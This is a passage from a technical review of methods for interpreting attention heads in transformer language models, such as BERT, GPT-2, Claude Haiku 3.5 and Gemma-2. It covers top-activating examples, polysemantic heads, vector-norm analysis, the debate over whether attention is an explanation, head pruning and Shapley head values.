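To check, the researcher replaced "cat" with "dog" in a test sentence, and the head's attention moved from "a" to "o". In each case, the head attended to the letter that followed the previous occurrence of the current letter. It was an induction head, and quotation marks had no special role in where it attended.

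The head's weights also favoured a closing bracket after an opening one, so the researcher then tested whether the head tracked open brackets. In "A (B (C) D", the first opening bracket is still unclosed and the second has been closed. The head gave more attention to the second, so it was probably following the most recent opening bracket. A similar prompt would be a useful test for the CodeLlama head too.

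The evidence is thin. It consists of a handful of hand-written prompts, some of which didn't fit the induction pattern, and nobody else appears to have repeated the work. The researcher called these checks suggestive and expressed more confidence in the measurements than in the interpretations. But the prompts did produce a counterexample, which is enough to refute the claim that a head always attends to the unclosed mark.

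### Templates are a narrow sample

Controlled sentences offer less variety, and a test can't measure the effect of anything the researcher holds fixed. In the agreement sentences that Lin and colleagues print, both nouns are always animals, so their results don't show whether BERT would treat an inanimate subject the same way. Rai and colleagues generated 350 training prompts for each sub-task, but the prompts differ only in a three-digit number. This is closer to testing one prompt 350 times than to testing 350 different prompts, so a small margin of error can make the score seem more widely applicable than it is.

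Template sentences can also be strange. Few people write "the cat that can comfort the dogs does sleep". A head that fails to find the subject in such a sentence might still find it in ordinary prose, where there are more clues in the words. A head might also pass on the template because of a regularity the writer didn't notice, such as a distractor that is always in the same position.

As with the treebank counts, a head can pass a controlled test and still do something unrelated at other words or in other kinds of text. In "The dog near the ball moved", a test of the subject rule uses only the attention map's row for "moved". Adding more sets of the same kind would make that result more precise, but it would leave the rows for the other five words unexamined.

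## What heads do across ordinary text

A survey of a head covers every word in a large sample of ordinary text, whereas treebank counts and controlled sentences cover words picked in advance, such as the verb in a template. The researcher runs the model on the sample, records the head's attention from each token, and reads some of the passages to see what the head responds to. A few thousand passages can produce millions of rows of attention weights, too many to read, so the conclusions depend on which rows the researcher looks at.

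### Ranking text by the strongest response

Researchers often begin with top-activating examples, the texts in a sample that a head or other component responds to most strongly. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, used such examples to describe heads in GPT-2 small. For each head, they ranked 100,000 Wikipedia sentences by the largest attention weight between any two tokens. They ignored attention to the first token of each sentence, an attention sink that received 57% of all attention on average and more than 97% in some heads.

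The top sentences were often easy to describe. In head 10 of layer 10, acronyms attended to the phrase they stand for, as in "Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA)". In head 2 of layer 11, commas attended to the place name before them, as in "Amman, Jordan", which probably helps the model predict the country. Neither pattern is a standard dependency relation, so counting those relations in a treebank would not have found them.

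A head's strongest responses can be unlike its usual ones. Suppose a head links verbs to their subjects in 60% of 100,000 sentences, with weights of around 0.5, and links the parts of a date in 500 sentences, with weights above 0.9. In a ranking by attention weight, the 500 sentences with dates will come first. Someone who reads only the top hundred will call this a date head and miss that it links verbs to their subjects in most of the sample.

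Ranking by the maximum also uses only one attention weight from each sentence. A sentence of 28 tokens, about the average length in this corpus, has 378 weights in a left-to-right model, even excluding those on the first token. Vig and Belinkov observed that most heads "captured multiple types of patterns", but their printed examples show one pattern for each of three heads. For the place-name head, they print the sentences ranked 1, 3 and 4, omitting the second.

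Averaging over the whole sample avoids this problem but can mislead in another way. Vig and Belinkov also measured how much of each head's attention runs between grammatically linked tokens:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\text{total weight between linked tokens}}{\text{total weight}}$$

Head 11 of layer 4 had the highest score, 0.42. Its attention also varied least with the content of the text, because it attends to the previous token. In this corpus, 42% of neighbouring token pairs have a grammatical link, so a head can score 0.42 by always attending to the previous token, without using any information about grammar.

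### Sampling weak responses too

The code that Luger and colleagues released with HeadVis instead sorts passages by the head's largest weight, divides them into ten groups, and samples from each, so a user can browse from the strongest responses to the weakest. In the invented example, the dates would appear in only 5% of the top group's passages, and the links between verbs and subjects would be obvious.

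The lower groups also contain passages where a proposed rule fails. If a head is supposed to link verbs to their subjects, the most informative passages may be those that are full of verbs and subjects but get almost no response from the head, and top-activating examples will never include these.

A small sample from each group can still miss rare behaviour. If something happens in 5% of a group's passages, a random sample of ten will miss it about 60% of the time. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 59 passages. Ranking by strength would find the dates immediately, so the two methods work best together.

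### The same neuron in different corpora

The choice of corpus can completely change what a component appears to mean. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, though for neurons and directions rather than attention heads. A neuron here is one of the 768 entries in the vector that the smaller BERT's last layer produces to represent a sentence, and a direction is a weighted combination of those entries.

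In Quora questions, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who used only one of these corpora would have had a clear and convincing label for the neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of ten sentences from four corpora, without telling them how each set had been chosen. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set.

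| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The random directions are a null model, since there is no reason to expect BERT to use them for anything in particular. They looked as meaningful as the neurons, so a shared pattern in the top ten sentences is very weak evidence for a label. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

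The study attributes much of this to the data and the model. Each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the highest-scoring sentences in one corpus have little in common with those in another. BERT also gives similar vectors to similar sentences, so the sentences that score highest in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Annotators' imagination may also have contributed. One annotator found a pattern in 56% of the sets, and another found an average of 1.6 per set.

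For each neuron and each of 915 common tokens, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. In each of the four corpora, 23% to 30% of the neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed one in all four.

An attention map links two specific tokens, so readers are less likely to see a vague shared topic in it than in a list of whole sentences. But a head's strongest examples still depend on the corpus. In a collection of novels with few acronyms, the strongest examples for GPT-2's acronym head would probably show something else.

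### A head with three behaviours

Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to study heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on a broad sample of text. Earlier work had identified one of them as a "line width" head, which attends from one line break to the previous one and helps the model track the length of the current line. The same head does two other things on ordinary text.

| Behaviour | Attending token | Attended token |
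|---|---|---|
| Line width | a line break | the previous line break |
| Years | "776" in "1776" | "1" |
| Split words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |

A head is polysemantic if it carries out several unrelated behaviours on different inputs. Three such behaviours accounted for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues browsed. The head's original label was correct for line breaks, but it would be a poor guide to what the head does in a history book.

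Behaviours that look different to a reader could still be the same computation in the head, because different tokens can have similar vectors. To check this, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The head's query, key and output vectors all formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. The researchers treat this analysis as a way to generate hypotheses, since a visible difference between vectors may have no effect on attention. They leave a more direct test for future work, which would replace the head with three simpler ones, each with one behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original.

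Even a correctly identified behaviour can have limits that don't appear in the examples. The model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into tokens in the same way, and the examples suggested that the head links the two parts of all of them. The researchers also used attribution to break the attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the attended token, and the results were again consistent with the whole range. But when they tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

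Neither method could easily have revealed this, because both start from cases where the head does attend. The 13 missing years are a tiny part of the range, though they presumably appear more often in modern text than most medieval years do. Finding the cut-off required testing the rule on inputs where it might fail, which can be done with controlled sentences.

### The answer-selection head

Earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5 had found a head that helps the model answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct answer and copying its label. In the broad sample, none of this head's top-activating examples was a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues were not surprised, because such questions make up a small part of ordinary text and a model is unlikely to have a head that handles only them.

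This time, principal component analysis produced one continuous cloud rather than clusters, so the researchers examined feature attributions for a few examples, including a function that classifies sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers. In each, when the model was about to produce content it had marked as relevant, the head attended to that content and copied it. Choosing the answer to a multiple-choice question may be one case of this wider behaviour.

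Each example involved different features, so the head could still have many behaviours that follow a similar template. The researchers took the feature for "correct answer" and looked for other features that the head's key weights treat similarly. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, although these point in almost unrelated directions before the head processes them. For the year behaviour of the line-width head, the nearest features were all about years.

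Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single broad behaviour, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and could not state the behaviour precisely enough to test it on the rest. "Attends to relevant content" fits almost any sensible-looking line in an attention map, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

### Why "Ivory" attended to "a"

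A third head in the same study attended mostly between names of places, people and teams, but the obvious explanations did not fit its behaviour. It attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. In a test sentence the researchers wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

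These examples suggested that the head attends to the item that doesn't belong. Luger and colleagues named this "same-set suppression" and tested it on 185 sentences that list five cities and claim they are all in one country, when one is elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Random choice among the five cities would give 20%.

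Despite that clear result, the researchers could not reliably recognise the pattern in ordinary text. Some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places, and others showed attention between places in the same region, with no odd one out. The researchers concluded that they had isolated part of what the head does with places.

In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. Nothing about the word "a" explains this. Attribution showed that the main contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a".

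The Zambian feature came from another head in an earlier layer. That head attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit mentioned earlier in the passage, and wrote information about Zambia into the vector at "a". A reader could not have worked this out from the words and the map alone.

The researchers then changed the country in the passage and measured the attention to "a" again.

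| Word in place of "Ivory Coast" | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

As the hypothesis predicts, the head attended least when the new word belonged with Zambia. But a typical replacement from elsewhere in Africa also lowered the weight, from 0.87 to 0.27. The difference between Zambia and other countries accounts only for the gap between 0.08 and 0.27, so something else about "Ivory Coast" must account for the rest of the drop. The passage was also a top example, so its original weight was probably unusually high.

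The direction of attention also differs. In the constructed sentences, a country attended to the city that didn't fit, while here the country that doesn't fit is the one attending. Luger and colleagues were not surprised, because they regard the constructed sentences as one narrow case of a broader behaviour.

### How common are polysemantic heads?

By 2023, researchers had documented a polysemantic head in detail, in a model with four attention layers and no feedforward layers. They noticed that head 4 of layer 1 acted as an induction head in one part of a prompt and attended to the previous few tokens in another. They then classified about 5 million rows of the head's attention weights from 5,000 random samples of the model's training text. They counted a row as classified only if one known behaviour explained at least 95% of it.

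Heads most often attended to the previous few tokens. The next most common behaviour was inactivity, where a head puts nearly all its weight on the markers at the start and end of the text. Many rows fitted none of the categories. For two tokens that combine a line break with indentation, about 87% of rows were unclassified. Most of these probably came from another behaviour, in which a new line of code attends to an earlier line with deeper indentation.

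To test whether these behaviours affected the model's predictions, the researchers built prompts for three of them. At the crucial token in each prompt, they redirected all of the head's attention to the start of the text. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was still correct.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Intact | Attention redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% |
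| Deeper indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% |
| Previous tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% |

All three behaviours seen in the attention map help the model on at least some inputs. But the researchers designed the prompt templates to elicit each behaviour, so these figures don't show how often the head matters in ordinary text.

The best-known estimate of how many heads are like this comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal vectors down into features, on the combined output of the 12 heads in each layer of GPT-2 small. Each feature is a long vector with a section for each head, and the length of a section indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. Head $k$'s share of feature $i$ is

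$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

where $d_{i,k}$ is head $k$'s section of the vector. For each of the 144 heads, they took the ten features with the largest shares and read examples of text that activated them. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130 heads, or 90%, apparently had at least two different tasks.

They checked one of these heads without using features. The features of head 2 in layer 10 suggested that it both repeats digits from earlier in the text and completes web addresses. On prompts written for each task, removing this head harmed the model's predictions more than removing any other head in the layer.

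The 90% figure could be too low, because the top ten features are also selected by strength, and a head with ten related features may have an unrelated eleventh. It could also be too high, because it depends on someone's judgement of which features are related. In an earlier write-up of the survey, the researchers called head 10 of layer 5 polysemantic because all ten of its features respond to the general context of a passage, but the contexts are unrelated. They acknowledged that it could equally be a single "context" head. In the same write-up, they counted another eight heads in which all but one or two features were related.

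One behaviour can be split across many features and so look like several behaviours. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of separate features for induction across their models, each predicting a different token. A reader who knows about induction will group these together, but may not recognise a less familiar behaviour that is split in the same way. Kissane and colleagues' estimate is therefore good evidence that simple labels fail for most heads in GPT-2 small, but weaker evidence about how many behaviours each head has.

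### A wrong label or a narrow one

When a head does more than its label describes, the label may cover just one of several unrelated behaviours, as with the line-width head, or one case of a wider behaviour that nobody has identified yet, as perhaps with the answer-selection head.

The second reading has strong support in the case of head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small. Studies of narrow tasks had found heads that lower the probability of the correct answer, and had given them names such as "negative name mover" and "anti-induction" heads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) argues that this head has one main role that explains such results. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has already appeared. The head attends to "love" and lowers its probability, which makes "war" more likely.

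McDougall and colleagues tested this description by removing everything from the head except this mechanism and measuring how much of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions remained. Over a large sample of web text, 76.9% remained. In the 1% of cases where the head had the greatest effect, 88.1% remained. Testing only the strongest cases would therefore have overestimated how much the description explains. Even this unusually thorough account leaves almost a quarter of the effect across the full sample unexplained.

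Head 5 of layer 1 in the same model is a less certain case. The survey of GPT-2 small described it as handling successions or pairs, while a student project in 2025 proposed three more general rules. First, a token attends to others in the same category, so "cat" attends to "dog" and "red" to "blue". Second, it does not attend to itself or to other copies of the same word. Third, if nothing else in the text belongs to its category, it attends to the start of the text. Monday attending to Tuesday fits both descriptions, because the two days are consecutive and belong to the same category.

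The project explained the second rule from the head's weights. If $x$ is a token's vector, the head's score between the token and itself is, ignoring the usual scaling,

$$s(x,x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(p_i\cdot x)^2$$

where the directions $p_i$ and the numbers $\lambda_i$ (eigenvalues) come from the symmetric part of the matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The squares can't be negative, so only negative eigenvalues can lower the score. Of the 64 eigenvalues that the project computed, 33 were negative. Shrinking them made tokens attend more to themselves.

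According to the project, the rules held across hundreds of sequences, but its main measurements used lists of shuffled words from hand-picked categories. It did not report how much of the head's attention in ordinary prose follows the rules. If the rules hold there, the head would be easy to mislabel. In "The tired dog chased the cat", it would attend from "cat" to "dog" because both are animals, but a researcher could conclude that the head attends from objects to animate subjects.

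Labels can also be too broad. Two heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small are both called induction heads, but Kissane and colleagues found that they respond to different amounts of repetition. Head 5 responds after a single repeated token, while head 1 mostly responds only after at least two. When they replaced one of the repeated tokens in real passages with longer repeats, leaving a single match, head 1's average attention to the token that induction would predict fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's was still 0.43.

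Newer models also contain heads that do not fit a single narrow label. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports heads in EuroLLM, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models that serve different relations for different translation problems and languages. It suggests that such a head's outputs share a component useful for several tasks, which favours the wider reading, but it does not identify that component.

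It is always possible to find a broader label for a head by making the label vague, so a broad label needs stronger evidence than a narrow one. The copy suppression account has done fairly well in a test it could have failed, but the account of the answer-selection head has not yet been tested in this way. For most heads, the safest label states the range it covers, such as "links the two parts of years from 1000 to 1986, among other things".

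Both readings assume that the head is the right unit to label, but *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that even attention to the previous token is usually spread across several heads.

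## Whether the attended word affects the output

An attention map shows how much weight a head gives each value vector, but not the vectors themselves. So even if a head always attends from verbs to their subjects, that attention may not affect the model's output.

### Long and short vectors

In the invented map, "chased" gives 0.81 of its attention to "dog" and 0.11 to "tired". Suppose the vector the head takes from "dog" has length 0.1, the one from "tired" has length 2, and the other two each have length 1.

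| Attended token | Weight | Length of vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.040 |
| tired | 0.11 | 2.0 | 0.220 |
| dog | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.081 |
| chased | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.040 |

"Tired" now contributes almost three times as much as "dog", although the heavy line in the map still runs to "dog".

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this observation into a measure. They wrote the output of a head at position $i$ as

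$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = (x_jW^V + b^V)W^O$$

where $b^V$ is a constant vector that BERT adds to every value. The usual analysis looks only at $\alpha_{ij}$. Their norm-based analysis uses $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$, the length of what the head actually adds to the mixture from token $j$.

"Attention is Not Only a Weight" reports the lengths of the vectors that the attention weights multiply, measured in the smaller BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean. Variation of that size can reverse the order of two similar weights, but it would rarely overturn a gap like the one between 0.81 and 0.11, because one vector would have to be more than seven times as long as the other. The invented example is therefore extreme but possible, since lengths in the head with the most variation ranged from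 0.96 to 12.66.

Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity had almost no correlation with the attention weight (0.06). A heavy line to "the" is therefore more likely to overstate how much the word contributes to the head's output than an equally heavy line to "dog". Kobayashi and colleagues also studied a German-to-English translation model, from which earlier researchers had extracted only noisy links between words and their translations. The links were more accurate when Kobayashi and colleagues used vector lengths instead of attention weights.

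A vector's length is still an incomplete measure of its influence. Two vectors of length 1 that point in opposite directions sum to zero, and later layers may not use the direction in which a long vector points. Length describes more accurately what goes into a head's output, but it doesn't show whether that output changes the model's prediction.

### Attention with nowhere to go

BERT's separator token is the clearest case of heavy attention with little effect. It receives more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. The token appears twice in a passage of up to 128 tokens, so evenly spread attention would give it about 1/64.

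Clark and colleagues considered two explanations for attention to the separator. The first is that the separator collects information about the whole passage for other heads to use. If so, heads should attend broadly from the separator, but they gave more than 90% of its attention to the two separators. The second is that attending to the separator is a "no-op", which a head defaults to when its function doesn't apply to the current word.

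To test the second idea, they computed the gradient of BERT's prediction error with respect to each attention weight, which measures how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes heavy, the gradients for those weights become very small, so paying slightly more or less attention to the separator makes little difference to what BERT predicts.

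By Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, separators contributed little to a head's output even when they received a lot of attention, because the vectors being weighted were short. Weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69 for separators, so the heads that attended to them most tended to produce the shortest vectors for them. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. The separators' small contribution supports the resting-state reading.

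Attention to a sink still affects the output, because it leaves less attention for other words. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a separator with a vector of length 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 to a word with a vector of length 2. The separator contributes 0.09 and the word contributes 0.2. If the separator were not there and the word received all the attention, the word would contribute 2, ten times as much. A display that hides the sink and rescales the other lines will therefore make a head that adds little to the output look as if it adds a lot.

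GPT-type models typically use the first token as an attention sink, so redirecting a head's attention to the start of the text can effectively switch the head off, as in the 2023 study of a head with several behaviours. Researchers still have to allow for sinks in large language models, as the 2026 steering study did by leaving the first token out of its shuffling.

### Is attention an explanation?

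In 2019, researchers began to dispute whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The dispute concerned single predictions, such as why a model classified one film review as negative, and mostly involved recurrent networks rather than transformers. A recurrent network processes a text word by word, carrying information forward from earlier words. In the models they studied, an attention layer then gave each word a weight, and a final layer made the prediction from the weighted sum.

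Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if the heavily weighted words were responsible for a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The first check compared two rankings of the words in each text, one by attention weight and one by the gradient, which measures how much the prediction responds to a slight change in a word. Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 for the recurrent model, so the two rankings agreed on about 68% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. On a task that separated posts about baseball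 from posts about hockey, τ averaged 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Agreement was similarly weak between attention weights and the effect of deleting words one at a time.

For its second check, "Attention is not Explanation" shuffled the attention weights or searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while barely changing the prediction. In one negative review, the original weights suggested that the word "waste" was mainly responsible for the verdict. Other weights pointed to "was" instead, but the model's score stayed at 0.01, so the two sets of weights can't both identify the word that was mainly responsible.

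Jain and Wallace also tested simpler models that process each word separately before averaging. In these models the weights agreed much better with the gradient, at about 0.65 on film reviews. The weights probably did worse in recurrent networks because the vector produced at "was" already contains information from "waste", so moving weight from one word to the other changes the output little. The same worry applies to the deeper layers of a transformer, where earlier heads have already moved information between words.

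Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how the alternative weights were made. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and changed the weights freely for each text separately. A model has to compute its weights for every text from the same parameters, so it may be unable to produce these alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to find adversarial weights, and they offered a small diagnostic network as another way to check whether weights are valid.

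They also rejected the assumption that attention has to be the only explanation to count as one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), which reviews the dispute, notes that they partly agreed with the first check and mainly criticised the second. They concluded that the earlier work had not disproved that attention is useful for interpretation.

Jain and Wallace's results count against the claim that the dark words in a heatmap are the reason for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply challenges a different claim, that attention weights can never help to explain a model. Neither study tested whether a head tracks grammar.

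Later work distinguished plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which describe what the model actually used. An attention map from a verb to its subject is highly plausible, but that is no evidence that it is faithful. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes how Serrano and Smith (2019) tested faithfulness by removing words to see how quickly the model's decision flipped. A ranking that combined each attention weight with its gradient predicted importance better than one based on the weight alone.

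*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* also cites a 2020 paper which found that attention in transformers focuses on syntactic structure, and gave this as a reason to use attention to explain a model as a whole. The review says this contradicts Jain and Wallace, but both results can be true, because heads may follow grammar across a corpus even if the weights in any one text are a poor guide to why the model made its prediction.

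### Pruning heads that count as syntactic

Researchers can test whether a model uses a grammatical head by removing it. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) did this in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, after labelling heads by how often they showed a given pattern. They studied models that translate from English into Russian, German and French, each with 48 encoder heads. They labelled a head syntactic if it found one of four grammatical relations at least 10% more often than a positional baseline did, and positional if its largest weight fell at the same distance at least 90% of the time.

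The table gives the accuracy of the best head in two English–Russian models, one trained on the WMT collection of translated text and the other on film subtitles, with the baseline in brackets.

| Attention | WMT (%) | Subtitles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verb to subject | 45 (35) | 77 (45) |
| Subject to verb | 52 (35) | 70 (45) |
| Verb to object | 78 (41) | 61 (46) |
| Object to verb | 73 (41) | 84 (46) |
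| Noun to adjective | 74 (72) | 81 (80) |

Of all the counts described here, the subtitle model has the best head for attention from verb to subject, at 32 points above its baseline. The best head in the WMT model is only 10 points above its baseline. Voita and colleagues suggested that this link is more important in the subtitle model because 53% of the subjects in subtitles are in the first or second person, compared with 9% in WMT, and Russian verbs change with the person. They left a proper test to future work. Subtitle sentences are also shorter, averaging 8 tokens rather than 24, so there are fewer other words a head could attend to instead of the subject.

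Voita and colleagues then multiplied the output of each head by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and trained the model further with a penalty for every open gate:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \times (\text{expected number of open gates})$$

Raising $\lambda$ closes more gates. The WMT model could lose 38 of its 48 encoder heads for a drop of 0.15 points in BLEU, a standard score for translation quality on which the full model gets about 30. The subtitle model could lose 44 for a drop of 0.25. Heads with positional and syntactic functions were the last to go, and a subtitle model with 17 heads left still had every function the researchers had identified. (A review by Kadem and Zheng says that positional heads were among the least important in this study, which is the opposite of what Voita and colleagues report.)

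A separate analysis also compared each head's contribution to the output with the size of its attention weights. Heads that concentrated their attention on a single token were generally the important ones. The clear exception was the most important head in the first layer, which spread its attention widely, so its map would have few heavy lines. This head favoured the rarest words in the sentence.

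The pruning result is good evidence that translation models benefit from attention along grammatical links. It is weaker evidence about any particular head, because the encoder kept learning while the gates closed. As heads were removed, some functions "drifted" to other heads, and positional heads began to track grammatical relations. The test data was also ordinary WMT text and subtitles with one overall score, so the study doesn't show whether the subject heads matter in passives, questions or relative clauses.

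### Preventing the pattern during training

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, asked whether a model needs grammatical attention in order to learn grammar. They trained BERT models from scratch and added a term to the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \left(\max_h \alpha^{h}_{ij} + \max_h \alpha^{h}_{ji}\right)$$

The sum covers pairs of grammatically linked words, and each maximum is over all the heads in the model. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative one rewards it.

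The grammar scores come from BLiMP, a set of 67 constructions with 1,000 pairs of sentences each. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other isn't, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is correct if it assigns the acceptable one a higher probability, so guessing gives 0.50. The table shows averages over three training runs after 100,000 steps. A lower prediction error is better.

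| Attention between linked words | Prediction error | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppressing grammatical attention lowered accuracy by 7 points, and after 300,000 steps the gap had grown to 13. This attention seems to help BERT learn grammar, although the suppressed model still did better than chance and must have learned some grammar in another way. Rewarding the pattern had not improved grammar at 100,000 steps and made the model worse at predicting words, so a model whose attention maps look more grammatical is not necessarily better.

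Chen and colleagues also compared 25 BERT models that differed only in their random starting point. How closely a model's attention followed grammar did not correlate significantly with its BLiMP accuracy or its prediction error. The training experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the attention directly, but they acknowledged that suppressing the pattern might also affect something closely associated with it. The penalty also covers all grammatical relations at once, and the main comparison averages all 67 constructions, so the experiment can't show what happens to a model that lacks only the link between verbs and subjects.

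### Sharing credit between heads

Removing one head at a time can miss an important head if another does the same job. Suppose a model judges a construction correctly 90% of the time with either or both of two heads, and 50% of the time with neither. Removing either head alone leaves accuracy at 90%, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters. Kadem and Zheng describe a study by Michel and colleagues (2019) in which most of BERT's 144 heads made little difference when removed individually. That result alone doesn't distinguish heads that do nothing from heads that have a substitute.

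Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging over many combinations. A head's value is the average change in accuracy when it joins a set of other heads:

$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{A \in Q}\left[V(A \cup h) - V(A)\right]$$

$V(A)$ is the accuracy with only the heads in $A$ switched on, and $Q$ is the collection of sets tried. In the example, whichever head is switched on first adds 40 points and the other adds none, so each gets a value of 20.

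Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, estimated Shapley head values for BERT and RoBERTa on each of BLiMP's 67 constructions. With 144 heads, there are too many combinations to try them all, so they used a random sample and stopped removing heads once fewer than half were left. They also trained small additions to each model so that it could pick the grammatical sentence from a pair. The values therefore describe the heads' role in that task, not in the models' original training task.

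The researchers grouped constructions that relied on similar heads into ten clusters per model. For the six clusters that largely matched between BERT and RoBERTa, they removed the ten heads with the highest values for one construction and measured the damage to the others. In three of BERT's clusters, the damage was significantly greater within the cluster than outside it. One covers words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context, another covers reflexives such as "himself", and the third mostly covers questions and clauses with a displaced word. The difference was not significant for the other three clusters, but two of them contained only two BERT constructions each, too few for a useful test.

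Two of the constructions test animacy. The active one contrasts "Phillip can talk to those waitresses" with "This pasta can talk to those waitresses", and the passive one contrasts "Lisa was kissed by the boys" with "Lisa was kissed by the blouses". In BERT, the two constructions fell into different clusters, so different heads may contribute to each. This result is only suggestive, because the passive construction landed in a mixed cluster of 25 constructions with no obvious theme. In RoBERTa, the two fell into the same cluster. BLiMP calls both tests of an animate subject, but in the passive sentences the subject is "Lisa" and the noun that changes is the agent after "by". A head that finds subjects and a head that finds agents would be useful in different sentences.

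### Reversing one head in Gemma-2

Arnold and Gröbner (2025), in *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models*, studied one head in a more recent model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-2. They wrote 100 prompts with the same structure. In one, the first two sentences state that a carpenter has a saw and a beam has a notch, and the third breaks off after "cuts the beam with a". The model can continue with "saw", the instrument, or "notch", an attribute of the beam. It continued with the instrument in 75% of the prompts, the attribute in 4% and some other word in 21%.

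To find the heads responsible, they took the vector that each of the 208 heads writes and calculated how much it directly raises the score of one word relative to the other:

$$\text{preference} = \text{head output} \cdot (u_{\text{attribute}} - u_{\text{instrument}})$$

The model uses the vectors $u$ to turn its final internal vector into a score for each word. A negative result means the head favours the instrument. Head 2 of layer 0 favoured instruments by far the most consistently. Arnold and Gröbner then multiplied its value vectors by negative numbers from −1 to −5, which reverses the head's output and, beyond −1, strengthens it. Instruments fell to 33% and attributes rose to 36%, leaving 31% for other words. Scaling other heads had much weaker effects.

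The head clearly influences which word comes next in these prompts, but its role is harder to determine. In all the examples printed in the body of the paper, the instrument comes from the first sentence and the attribute from the second, so a head that favours the first noun mentioned would behave the same way. Swapping the two sentences would show whether the head favours the instrument or the first noun. Changing the word the model generates also does not show that the head affects how the model interprets a phrase it has already read, such as "cuts the beam with a notch". Since every prompt uses the same active sentence frame, the result provides little evidence about questions, passives or phrases with other prepositions.

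### What damage can show

Removing a head usually means setting its output to zero. Later layers may never have received a zero from that head in training, so some of the damage can come from the unusual input rather than the loss of information. Fekete and Bjerva acknowledge this problem in their results. Replacing the output with its average over many texts reduces the risk, though an average may also be unlike anything the head produces for a real sentence.

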